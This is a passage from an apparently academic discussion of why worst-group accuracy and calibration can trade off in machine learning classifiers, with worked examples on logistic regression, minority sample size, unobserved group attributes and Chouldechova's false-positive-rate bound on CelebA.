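For squared loss, Liu and colleagues split the excess loss into three parts, which come from a limited model, a finite training sample, and an attribute that the input doesn't reveal. Each of these sources can create a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and calibration.

A limited model may need weights even to make good decisions, as it did when one straight line had to be used for two groups. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with a single population, where the probability of label 1 is x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) for two features between 0.1 and 1. The best boundary is x₁ = x₂ for a threshold of 50%, but x₁ = x₂ / 4 for a threshold of 20%. If the features are evenly spread, ordinary logistic regression scores inputs by x₁ − x₂. The inputs (0.1, 0.5) and (0.6, 1.0) then get the same score, so no threshold or calibration map can separate them, although their true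 probabilities are 17% and 38%. Upweighting label 1 would tilt the line towards the better boundary for the 20% threshold, but would make the probabilities worse elsewhere. A more flexible model could learn the true probabilities and use either threshold.

A shortage of minority examples limits any training method. Liu and colleagues construct problems in which every learned score has a calibration error of at least a constant times 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples from the smallest group. Halving the error then takes four times as many minority examples. Upweighting adds no examples and can make the estimates noisier, as Asiaee and Aryan's bound showed. Collecting more data from the minority group can improve both accuracy and calibration for that group, and Pleiss and colleagues also recommend it for COMPAS.

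If the input doesn't reveal a relevant attribute, people with the same input can have different true risks. In the earlier clinic example, the model cannot tell the two groups apart, so even the best model has an excess loss of 0.0036, and the bound allows a calibration error of up to 0.38 for the minority. The minority's actual calibration error under ERM is 0.18, and upweighting the minority lowers it only by raising the majority's.

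Parikh and colleagues' data fit this explanation. Their models did not receive the attribute as an input. On Adult and the two X-ray tasks, simple classifiers could recover it from ERM's internal representation with an AUROC of at least 0.93, and ERM's calibration gap was at most 0.32. On the other four datasets, the AUROC was 0.63 to 0.79, and the gap was 0.68 to 2.10. The datasets also differ in how much more common the label is in one group, so this comparison is only suggestive. Giving the model the attribute, where law and policy allow it, would remove this trade-off.

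A trade-off can also come from the decision threshold, even when the probabilities are perfect. If a calibrated model flags everyone with a probability of at least t, its PPV is at least t in every group. Chouldechova's identity then limits the false positive rate:

FPR ≤ [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − t) / t] · (1 − FNR)

In the CelebA test set, 2.3% of the men are blond. If a calibrated model uses a cut-off of 50% and finds 90% of the blond men, it can mislabel at most 2.1% of the other men. A model that finds as many blond men but mislabels 10% of the others would still have a WGA of 90% if it did as well on women, but no calibrated score could produce its decisions at that cut-off. A calibrated score could produce them with a cut-off of 10% for both sexes.
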